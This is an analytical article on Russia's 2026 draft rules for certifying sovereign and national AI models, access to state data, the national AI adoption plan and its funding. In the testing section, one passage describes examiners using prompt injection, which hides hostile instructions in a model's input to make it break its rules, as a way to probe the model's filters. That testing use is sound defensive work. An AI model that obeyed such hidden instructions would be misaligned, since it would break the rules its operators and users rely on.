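The ministry still cannot order another ministry to adopt AI. Chernyshenko now oversees both Mintsifry and state policy on AI adoption, so his office may handle the coordination that the press service announced on 3 November, with Mintsifry preparing the papers.

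The ministry soon made its first visible use of the new role. On 27 November *Vedomosti* reported in *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026) that the ministry and IT industry specialists had together written a package of documents on regulating and developing large foundation models.

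## Rules for large AI models drafted in late 2026

The ministry's package of 27 November contains draft rules on which models count as Russian, who tests them and what state data their developers may use. The ministry called the documents by-laws to the AI law and said it had posted them for public discussion, ПРАЙМ reported. The ministry wants the main provisions to take effect on 1 March 2027, the day the law's sovereign and national categories begin to apply.

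Officials discussed earlier versions of the rules with leading technology firms at the non-profit Digital Economy in late July and early August. At the time, Grigorenko's office expected the government to adopt the rules in the autumn, according to CNews, but they were still drafts at the end of November.

### Six resolutions and one package

In October Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that the ministry was preparing six government resolutions to fill in the details of the AI law, but it did not list them. Press accounts of the November package do not give the number of documents in it. Kommersant links to one entry on the federal portal for draft acts, project 173259, and Sostav mentions a separate document on state data.

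The two sets probably overlap heavily, since the same ministry wrote both under the same law within about six weeks. But the package is unlikely to contain everything the law requires. The law also lets the government reserve some uses for Russian models, and on 26 November Shadayev called this one of the main points still in dispute, according to Interfax. No account of the package mentions reserved uses, so if one of the six resolutions covers them, it was still to come.

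| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Planned start | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six implementing resolutions | In preparation in October, with no public list | Not announced for the whole set | The AI law, which leaves the details to the government |
| Criteria and procedure for model status | Draft in public discussion | 1 March 2027 | The AI law, through the government |
| Access to state data for training | Draft in public discussion | 1 March 2027 | The AI law, through the government |
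| Areas reserved for Russian models | Under discussion in the government | Not announced | The AI law, through the government |
| Method for training models on state research records | Due by 25 November, with no published result | Not announced | An instruction from the prime minister |

None of these powers comes from the ministry's statute. Since November, the statute has tasked the ministry with proposing better rules for large models, but the cabinet must adopt them. The ministry was already writing the criteria in August, three months before Resolution No. 1461, when its statute did not yet include this task.

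The drafts would, however, give the ministry duties that Resolution No. 1461 apparently did not. The ministry would receive developers' applications, check them and keep a public register of approved models. If the government adopts these rules, they will probably increase the ministry's practical influence over AI companies more than the change to its statute does.

The government has only three months to finish the consultation, settle objections from other ministries and sign the texts, and two months were not enough for the ministry's July draft. New duties on business usually require 90 days' notice, which would mean publication by 1 December, four days after the ministry announced the package. That rule may not apply here, because only developers who want the status have to meet the conditions.

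### What makes a model national

A sovereign model must be Russian throughout, so the harder cases are models that Russian companies build on foreign ones. In early August CNews, citing Kommersant, described the ministry's draft criteria for national status. The developer would have to be a Russian legal entity with exclusive rights to the model's training settings and architecture. These included its configuration files, its topology (how its layers connect), the source code for training and running it, and the settings of its context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once. CNews concluded that many AI companies would not qualify.

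The ministry described the test differently in its November statement. A developer must itself control the model's essential characteristics and be free to train it further, even if that changes what the model can do. The statement does not mention exclusive rights. The full draft may still require them, but if the ministry has dropped that requirement, many more companies could qualify.

T-Technologies, the group that owns the online bank T-Bank, released the model T-Pro 2.0 in 2025. Its engineers started from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters. They changed it to split Russian text into fewer pieces, then trained it further.

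T-Pro is easily large enough to fall under the law, but it could not qualify as a sovereign model. T-Technologies did not design the original network and cannot repeat Alibaba's training, because Alibaba has not published the data it used.

T-Pro's national status would have been doubtful under the August criteria. Alibaba's licence lets anyone use, change and sell its model, but gives nobody else exclusive rights to the parts Alibaba made, which include most of the architecture. T-Technologies could claim rights to its own changes and training code, and a lenient examiner might accept those as sufficient. A strict examiner would have to reject T-Pro and almost every other model built on a foreign base, although the law created the national category for exactly such models.

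Under the November wording, T-Pro has a much better chance. T-Technologies holds all the model's parameters, can run them on its own servers and can retrain them without asking Alibaba. A company that only sends its customers' questions to ChatGPT can do none of this. The choice of base model also matters, because some open models have narrower licences. Meta's terms for Llama 3, for example, forbid using it to operate critical infrastructure, one of the areas where the Russian government wants national models.

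T-Technologies would still have to prove that it is under Russian control. Because it is a listed company, this would depend on who controls its votes and on whether officials may combine the stakes of several Russian shareholders to reach more than 50%. It would also have to meet the law's data-centre requirement.

Shadayev, who was not sure the comparison was apt, likened a sovereign model to a child born into the family and a national one to a three-month-old adopted from China and then brought up. The comparison suggests that retraining makes a national model Russian. Yet the test, as the ministry describes it, is whether a developer can retrain the model, and it sets no minimum for how much retraining the developer must have done. A company that spent a few days adjusting Qwen might pass as easily as one that spent a year on it.

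Sberbank and Yandex, the two best-known developers, may end up in different categories. In June Antipov wrote in a headline that Sberbank fitted the sovereign category and Yandex the national one. The ministry's speaker in the Federation Council probably meant his two examples the same way in July.

### From the laboratory to the register

The procedure changed considerably between August and November. Antipov based his description of the earlier version on a *Vedomosti* report, whose sources were an IT company, an industry association and the ministry. Sostav gives the fullest account of the later version.

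| Step | Scheme discussed in August | Draft of 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own check | Required, using a common method based on risk | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Several accredited laboratories, after the application | One institute, before the application |
| Security agencies | Help write the criteria and separately check models for state systems | Must agree to an application before the final decision |
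| Final decision | Mintsifry | The government commission on digital development, on a proposal from the AI subcommission |
| Record | Not mentioned | Public register kept by Mintsifry |

Under the November draft, T-Technologies would first submit its T-Pro model to the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The institute would test whether the model complies with the law and with traditional values (Sostav says "cultural context"). If the institute's report was favourable, the company could apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and pass them to the security agencies. If the agencies agreed, the AI subcommission would propose the model for approval and the full commission would decide.

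The ministry has therefore lost the final decision it would have had under the August scheme. Nobody has explained why, but the health and education ministries, which sit on the subcommission, had an obvious interest in a collective decision because the status could determine what hospitals and schools may use. Chernyshenko heads the subcommission and chairs the commission's presidium, so if the presidium takes these decisions, he will preside over both the proposal and the approval.

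The security agencies seem to have gained the most. In August the FSB and FSTEC were to check only models intended for state information systems. Under the November draft, every application apparently goes to the security agencies, even for a model to be sold only to shops. If the agencies can withhold agreement without giving reasons or meeting a deadline, a company could pass every technical test and still wait indefinitely.

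Antipov describes the tests officials planned in August. The developer would submit a description of the model's architecture and of the filters that block forbidden requests and answers. The state and business would jointly prepare sets of test questions. Examiners would also try prompt injection, which means hiding hostile instructions in the text a model receives to make it break its rules. This can reveal weaknesses in the filters that the developer's description would not show.

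The values are much harder to test. Officials did not plan a new list, because the president's 2022 decree already names the values, which include civic-mindedness, justice and historical memory. An examiner can count how often a model gives bomb-making instructions, but it is far less obvious how to score an answer about whether a strike was just. Experts interviewed by *Vedomosti* wanted one common set of questions, results that another examiner could reproduce, and rules for retesting a model after an update. The ministry replied that large Russian developers already filter their models' answers, so it could build on their experience.

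That answer should reassure Sberbank and Yandex more than a small company with no such filters. A single institute should produce more consistent results than several competing laboratories would, and developers could not choose the most lenient examiner. But a company that disagreed with the institute would have nowhere else to go, and a queue there would delay the whole market. The several laboratories planned in August would have eased both problems, but they would have needed common tests to produce consistent results.

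Updates could make the queue longer. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that participants in the August meetings discussed rules for updated models, but the November accounts do not describe any. Valentin Malykh, who runs language-model development at MWS AI, part of the telecoms company MTS, told the newspaper in October that new leading models now appear every week. Sergei Karpovich of the IT group T1 warned that compulsory approval of every update would take considerable resources without guaranteeing error-free models. A sensible rule would require a new test when a developer changes the base model or retrains it heavily, and only a notice for small corrections.

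It is also unclear how a model would lose its status. In August the conditions for suspending or ending it were still under discussion with the industry, and the published accounts of the November draft do not include them. The likely grounds are a sale to foreign owners, a transfer of data abroad or a failed retest. Customers need to know the conditions as much as developers do. For example, if the government required hospitals to use an approved model that then lost its status, they would need time to replace it.

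### State data and the research register

A separate draft covers training approved models on government data. Developers could use datasets the state has already prepared. They could also request data not yet in its catalogues, which is useful because officials may not know what a developer needs. For example, a company training a model to answer questions about farm subsidies could ask for past decisions with the applicants' names removed.

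The draft excludes personal data and secrets protected by law. This could rule out much of the most valuable material, since Russian law protects tax, banking and medical secrets as well as state secrets. How much is excluded will depend largely on whether a record still counts as secret after officials remove everything that identifies a person. The ministry's earlier plan for opening datasets allowed access to anonymised medical and tax records, but the ministry did not settle this question in its November statement.

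After a strategy session on managing science and technology, Mishustin told Mintsifry, the science ministry, the economy ministry and the patent office, Rospatent, to work out by 25 November how sovereign and national models could train on data from a "unified system" while protecting intellectual property. ComNews reported the instruction on 7 August.

The economy ministry told ComNews that the system is the state register of civilian research and development, which the science ministry runs. Yekaterina Tilling, a partner at the law firm Birch Legal, read the instruction the same way. She said the register contains information on civilian research paid for from the federal budget, including patents, dissertations and software. Vyacheslav Degtyarev of K2 Integration understood the plan more broadly, as central access to many kinds of government data through the national open-data portal.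 The economy ministry's interpretation is more reliable, because it was one of the four bodies that received the instruction. The other three did not answer ComNews.

Such a register would be valuable for training because it holds technical Russian text that is hard to find elsewhere. But the AI law already lets developers of approved models train on any work they have obtained lawfully, without the owner's consent. Once the state gave a developer a lawful copy of a research report, the institute that wrote it might have no say in how it was used for training. Any protection would therefore have to be part of the terms of access. The four bodies could leave out unpublished work, let institutes withhold particular files, or charge developers and share the money with the authors. Institutes that have not yet applied for a patent face the greatest risk, because their invention could be harder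 to protect if a model's output revealed it.

No public evidence shows whether the four bodies met the deadline. They may have sent the government a proposal without publishing it, since the instruction required them only to work out a mechanism. Mintsifry announced its draft on state data two days after the deadline. That draft could contain part of the mechanism, but accounts of it mention neither copyright nor the research register. Mintsifry also could not have solved the problem alone, because another ministry controls the data.

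### Who would have to use Russian models

In August Antipov listed incentives for developers to go through this process: preferences in state purchasing and in especially important IT projects, access to government data, and priority in certain sectors. Izvestia, a newspaper whose website receives funding from the ministry, also listed simpler paperwork and help with renting space in data centres. In November the ministry promised developers of approved models priority in state support.

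The list of sectors where Russian models might have guaranteed customers has also grown. In June Grigorenko's office expected Russian models to be used first in important critical infrastructure, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In August Digital Economy named education and public services. In November Shadayev said that a strategy session with the prime minister had settled on four areas for stricter rules: education, health care, public administration and critical information infrastructure.

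Shadayev described two camps. One would allow only sovereign models in these areas, while the other wants to let organisations install free foreign models and train them further. He acknowledged that open models are sometimes stronger than Russian ones and that it is very hard to compete with a good free product. But Russian developers need paying customers if they are to invest in better models.

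As a compromise, Shadayev's ministry would make sovereign or national models compulsory in the four areas, with some exceptions, but let organisations run an open foreign model alongside them. Staff could give both models the same task and compare the answers. He argues that this would push Russian developers to improve their "harness", the software that gives a model instructions and tools, even where the model itself is weaker.

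The comparison would be useful, but the compromise guarantees Russian developers sales even if nobody uses their models. A school could pay for a national model and do its work with a free Chinese one. It would also have to pay to run both systems. If the government wants to know whether Russian models are catching up, it will have to collect and publish the comparisons, and Shadayev did not say who would do that.

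He did not consider the requirements for qualifying extremely restrictive. He expected at least two sovereign models and a larger number of national ones, with the first candidates in the spring of 2027. He said the ministry always wants more Russian products in its registers because that means more competition.

His forecast is plausible for national models if the looser November test survives. It is less plausible for sovereign models, because few Russian companies can afford to train a competitive large model from scratch. A hospital that had to choose between two suppliers would have little power to bargain over the price. Smaller developers also have to pay for tests and lawyers, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta warned in October that safety rules could strengthen the largest companies for this reason. Shadayev's larger group of national models is therefore the more realistic source of competition,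 but only if Russian companies are allowed to keep building on foreign models.

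## The national plan for AI adoption and its funding

Demand for Russian models will depend partly on the national plan for AI adoption, which will set targets for 2027–2030 in the economy, social services and government. Mishustin announced on 24 November 2026 that the government had prepared the draft that Putin ordered earlier in the year. He was speaking at a strategy session on AI, probably the one where officials settled on four areas for stricter rules on Russian models. According to RIA Novosti's *В России подготовили проект национального плана внедрения ИИ в экономику* (2026), he said the plan's measures dealt with specific problems and should bring better goods and services, and savings in time, money and administration.

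Two days later, at Sberbank's AI conference in Moscow, Putin proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036 and approving a national action plan, according to *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ и утвердить план действий до 2036 года* (2026) in the online newspaper Vek. He most likely meant the draft plan that Mishustin had just announced. If so, the plan's targets would end six years before the extended strategy does, and the government would need a second set of targets for those years.

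### Sectors, targets and responsible bodies

Grigorenko's office gave the most detailed description of the plan at the end of September, when he still headed the AI subcommission. The draft then had more than 170 federal indicators in 16 sectors, and 32 government bodies were responsible for meeting them, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Separate indicators for each sector and for the whole country would measure the growth of the AI market and how widely organisations use the technology.

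The plan also has a chapter on support for developers and companies that adopt AI, and a list of rules that slow AI down and that officials want to change. The subcommission's working groups drew up the list with government agencies and the AI industry. It covers access to data, developers' working conditions, adoption and infrastructure. It could include rules such as the 70-day approval procedure for foreign researchers, which the economy ministry has complained about.

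| | Targets for 2026 | Draft in July | Draft in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2026 | 2027–2030 | 2027–2030 |
| Indicators | Nearly 200 | No number announced | More than 170 |
| Sectors | 13 | 19 | 16 |
| Responsible federal bodies | 20 | No number announced | 32 |

The number of sectors fell from 19 to 16 over the summer. In July, Grigorenko said the 19 sectors covered practically the whole economy, from finance to tourism and agriculture, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Officials may have merged some sectors or left out those for which they could not agree on targets.

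The new plan would divide fewer targets among more bodies than in 2026, reducing the average from about ten targets per body to about five. That should make it easier to see which bodies have missed a target.

Putin asked for a plan that covers each region as well as the country as a whole, which will add many more targets. Even ten indicators for each of the 89 regions would give officials almost 900 to track, on top of the federal ones.

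Federal agencies already report on their 2026 targets through a government information system, and the government's Analytical Center checks the entries. Grigorenko called this the "first approach" to introducing AI systematically, according to IIS, so the government will probably keep the system for 2027–2030. It is less clear who would check the regional figures. The regional AI commissions could collect them, but each regional leader heads the commission that would report that leader's results.

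### What would count as success by 2030

In November 2025, Putin announced the aim that all key industries use AI products by 2030, with AI assistants and agents in most management and production processes. Taken literally, the first part is easy to achieve, because an industry would qualify if one company used one chatbot. The second part is much more demanding, but how demanding depends on what officials count as a process and how often people must use the AI.

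The indicators are supposed to make the aim more precise. Grigorenko said in July that they emphasised real effects, namely higher profit and revenue and lower costs, and that more than 350 agencies and organisations were taking part in discussions about them. Measuring these effects is clearly better than counting pilot projects, but it is also much harder, because profits rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to AI.

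Suppose a factory installs a fault-detection program on one of two similar production lines. Over a year, the share of defective goods falls from 4% to 3% on that line, but also from 4% to 3.5% on the other, because the factory has bought better steel. The program has then reduced defects by about half a percentage point, but a manager who looked only at the first line would report twice as much. Few companies will make this comparison unless the ministry that collects the figures asks for it.

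Government offices do not make a profit, so they need other measures of success. Soslan Gabuev, a deputy head of department at Mintsifry, told a forum in October that an AI project that changes no indicator raises questions. But he said success cannot always be put in numbers, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. In the public sector, he would also consider whether people trust the technology, whether the data is safe, whether officials can interpret the results and who is responsible for the decision. These checks matter because a benefits office could halve its processing time with a program that wrongly rejects disabled applicants.

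Officials may also set targets they are sure to meet. The target in the national strategy, as Putin amended it in 2024, is to raise the yearly value of services for developing and introducing AI from 12 billion roubles in 2022 to at least 60 billion in 2030. The value had already reached almost 37 billion by 2025, so growth of about 10% a year would now be enough, and inflation could provide a good part of that.

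Petr Ototsky of the Presidential Academy, a state university that trains officials, told RIA Novosti that the government should measure the return on individual projects and correct the plan when necessary. He also argued for continuing to experiment, because nobody knows what AI will make possible in 2027–2030, ПРАЙМ reported. That uncertainty is a good reason not to fix 170 targets for four years. A target that looks ambitious in 2026 could be easy to meet by 2028, and officials could meet it while missing much more useful applications.

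### What the plan leaves to the ministry and to others

The draft plan has a separate strand on AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a task in several steps, such as finding data and then working with it in other software. Mintsifry is testing Russian agents that would help officials analyse legal acts, documents and data, according to Парламентская газета. The government wants to extend the practice to other parts of the economy later. Published accounts of the draft give Mintsifry no other task by name.

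This suits the ministry's new role because agents normally run on large foundation models, which Resolution No. 1461 covers, and the ministry can turn what it learns from the tests into guidance for other agencies. The most important lesson may be when to stop an agent and have a person check its work. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will correctly complete only about two-thirds of tasks that require 20 correct steps. An official who checks a few important steps could catch many of the errors without redoing the whole task.

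Much of the rest of the plan lies outside the resolution. At the strategy session, Mishustin gave examples of AI in hospitals, in farming and on the roads. These mostly involve specialised programs, such as ones that read scans or steer vehicles. Mintsifry's statute therefore gives it a role in only part of what the government wants to coordinate.

The ministries for each sector will therefore do most of the work on the plan. If the agriculture ministry wants farmers to use AI to monitor their fields, it has to choose a realistic target, find out what farmers will pay for and report the results. Mintsifry can help with data and technical standards, but it knows little about farming. Chernyshenko, who heads the subcommission, can question a target that looks too easy.

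The presidential commission is less involved in the daily work. Its tasks include monitoring and coordinating AI adoption, and in July it reviewed proposals on introducing AI, according to the Kremlin.

### Approved money and proposed money

Russia funds AI mainly through the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", which has been part of the national project on the data economy since 2025. The money comes from the federal budget, which parliament approves every autumn for the coming year and provisionally for the following two, so the later figures can change. A ministry's announcement that it plans to support an industry is a much weaker commitment, because the Finance Ministry still has to agree and parliament still has to provide the money.

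The first version of the project, for 2021–2024, had planned funding of roughly 30 billion roubles, including private money, or about 7.5 billion a year. CNews wrote in November 2026 that the state spends tens of billions of roubles on introducing AI, a figure that probably covers several years.

The ministry wants to add a new scheme of cheap loans and grants for pilot tests of AI products. It could cost up to 10 billion roubles a year, Kommersant reported. That maximum is more than the yearly average for the whole first project, and more than a quarter of what Russian customers paid for AI development services in 2025. In early November, Kommersant still described the scheme as planned.

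| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to AI startups, January–November 2022 | More than 1.6 billion roubles | Paid |
| Reserve fund for AI, October 2023 | About 1.2 billion roubles | Released by government order |
| Federal project, 2021–2024 | Roughly 30 billion roubles | Planned total, including private money |
| State spending on AI adoption, according to CNews | Tens of billions of roubles | Current spending, probably over several years |
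| New loans and pilot grants | Up to 10 billion roubles a year | Ministry's proposal |
| Support measures in the national plan | No amount announced | Draft |

The 10 billion roubles could be either the cost to the budget or the total that banks may lend. In Russian schemes of this kind, a bank usually lends at a reduced rate and the state pays it the difference. If the state covered ten percentage points of interest, 1 billion roubles a year would support 10 billion in loans. The scheme would therefore be much larger if the 10 billion is the cost to the budget.

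Loans and grants also suit different companies. A loan has to be repaid, so it helps a company that already has customers and needs to buy servers. A grant is better for a small developer that has to prove its product works before anyone will buy it. A cheap loan to a large company such as Sberbank, which can borrow easily, might pay for something the company would have done anyway.

It is unclear who would choose the projects. Under a loan scheme, banks normally pick the borrowers from those who meet the ministry's conditions, and they prefer companies that are likely to repay. For grants, Russian ministries often use a state fund that holds competitions and asks experts to score the applications. The fund that supports small innovative companies did this for AI startups under the first federal project. The rules the ministry drafted in November would also give developers of approved sovereign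 and national models priority in state support, so the choice may partly depend on which models have passed its approval procedure.

Chernyshenko oversees the national project. Mintsifry distributes most of the federal project's money and signs agreements with the recipients. The Treasury makes the payments, and the Accounts Chamber, which audits the budget for parliament, can examine the results afterwards.

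These controls are better at finding unspent money than wasted money. In March 2026 Grigorenko reported that officials had carried out 99.9% of the planned activities in the government's priority digital projects in 2025 and spent 99.95% of the money, according to AK&M's *Dmitry Grigorenko* (2026). The figures cover digital projects in general, with no separate figures for AI. They show good discipline, but a pilot that spent its whole grant on a program nobody used would count as a success on both measures. Measuring the projects' effects, which Grigorenko promised to do from 2027, is therefore especially important for the grants.

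### How much AI Russia already uses

Mishustin gave the most recent official figures in a speech on 24 November. Services for developing and introducing AI were worth almost 37 billion roubles in 2025, or about $460 million at November's exchange rate, Агентство «Москва» reported. Their value had tripled since 2022, while organisations' investment in adopting AI had doubled, according to *Правительство Мишустина содействует развитию искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a favourable commentary on the session by the economist Mikhail Delyagin.

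Both comparisons seem to be in current prices. Russian consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over those three years, so the real increases were probably closer to 2.4 times for services and 1.6 times for investment. CNews also found that the Russian AI market was growing twice as fast as the overall IT market.

However, sales of services are an imperfect measure of AI use. They probably leave out most of the AI that Sberbank and Yandex build for themselves, as well as the free tools that employees use. They can also include expensive systems that customers bought and then abandoned. A survey asking a representative sample of organisations how often their staff use AI, and for what, would be a better measure. Mishustin's figures are totals, given without a method or sample.

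He also said that delivery robots had completed more than 2 million orders in Russian cities, and that driverless lorries had covered more than 20 million kilometres on federal highways in four years. An ordinary long-distance lorry might cover 120,000 kilometres a year, so about forty of them would drive that far in the same period. This is a serious test of the technology but a tiny part of Russian road freight.

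### Chest scans as an example

Russian hospitals provide the best example of AI that has moved well beyond a few trials into regular use. Mishustin said that radiologists now use AI in almost a quarter of chest X-rays and CT scans. The program marks possible signs of disease, and a doctor always makes the final diagnosis.

It does not show how much patients benefit. To measure that, the health ministry would need to know how many illnesses doctors miss with and without the program, how long they take over each scan and how often the program raises a false alarm.

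When a disease is rare, a program's false alarms can outnumber the cases it finds. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a program finds 95 of them but also flags 5% of the healthy patients, or 495 people. Only about one in six of the patients it flags will be ill. The program can still save doctors time if they can dismiss the false alarms quickly, but it could create more work than it saves if they have to order another scan for each one.

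Hospitals reached this level before the government had approved the national plan, and mostly before Resolution No. 1461. The health ministry and the regions could introduce the technology without waiting for Mintsifry because they already controlled the hospitals, the budgets and the medical rules. Doing so without Mintsifry will be harder for a program that needs data from several ministries.

### Better coordination or more computing power

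The argument for a single coordinator is that some problems can't be solved by one ministry alone. A developer may need records from one agency, permission from another and a customer in a third, and any of the three can delay the project. Working groups that include all the agencies can find such obstacles and propose one set of changes, as the subcommission's working groups did for the plan. A coordinator can also prevent ministries from paying separately for versions of the same AI assistant.

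The lack of a strong coordinator did not prevent companies from buying AI. The market for AI services tripled in years when responsibility for AI was divided and then moved from one ministry to another. Growth might have been faster with a strong coordinator, and some of it reflects a worldwide boom that began with ChatGPT in late 2022.

Computing power is probably a more serious limit. According to Delyagin, Mishustin said that Russia has the full "technological chain" for building large generative models, even without borrowing open components. The economy ministry, however, has complained of a shortage of computing power and a lack of Russian chips. Both statements can be true if Mishustin meant that Russian engineers know how to design and train a model from scratch. They still need processors, which Russia mostly imports and which Western export controls make harder to buy.

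The government's decisions suggest it takes the shortage seriously. The 2024 version of the strategy aims to increase the combined computing power of Russian supercomputers almost fourteenfold between 2022 and 2030, and Putin has obliged private data centres to reserve part of their capacity. A coordinator can help during a shortage by deciding who uses the available chips first, but it cannot produce more chips.

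Staff are also scarce, although the numbers are improving. Russian universities produced 8,500 graduates in AI subjects in 2025, 20% more than planned, according to Парламентская газета. The strategy aims for 15,500 a year by 2030, which would require growth of about 13% a year. The Top-AI programme, which runs at 22 universities in only 13 regions, trains nearly 9,500 students for advanced work. More than a thousand of the country's roughly 40,000 schools offer a course on AI outside normal lessons.

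Hospitals and city administrations outside those 13 regions may find it especially hard to hire people who can test a model, so they would gain the most from shared guidance from Mintsifry. This is probably the strongest practical argument for giving the ministry a central role, and issuing guidance does not require any power over other ministries.

Coordination could make a real difference to data access, which is partly a legal problem. Officials can agree on how to remove names from tax or medical records and on what developers may do with the anonymized data. No single agency has much reason to share its records alone, since it would take the blame for a leak while others benefited.

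Weak demand is harder for the central government to fix. Chernovol noted that more than half of large and medium-sized companies already see high costs as an obstacle, and a pilot grant covers only the trial. After that, a company will probably keep using AI if it saves more than it costs to run. Otherwise, an official target can make the company keep the program, but the program will add to its costs.
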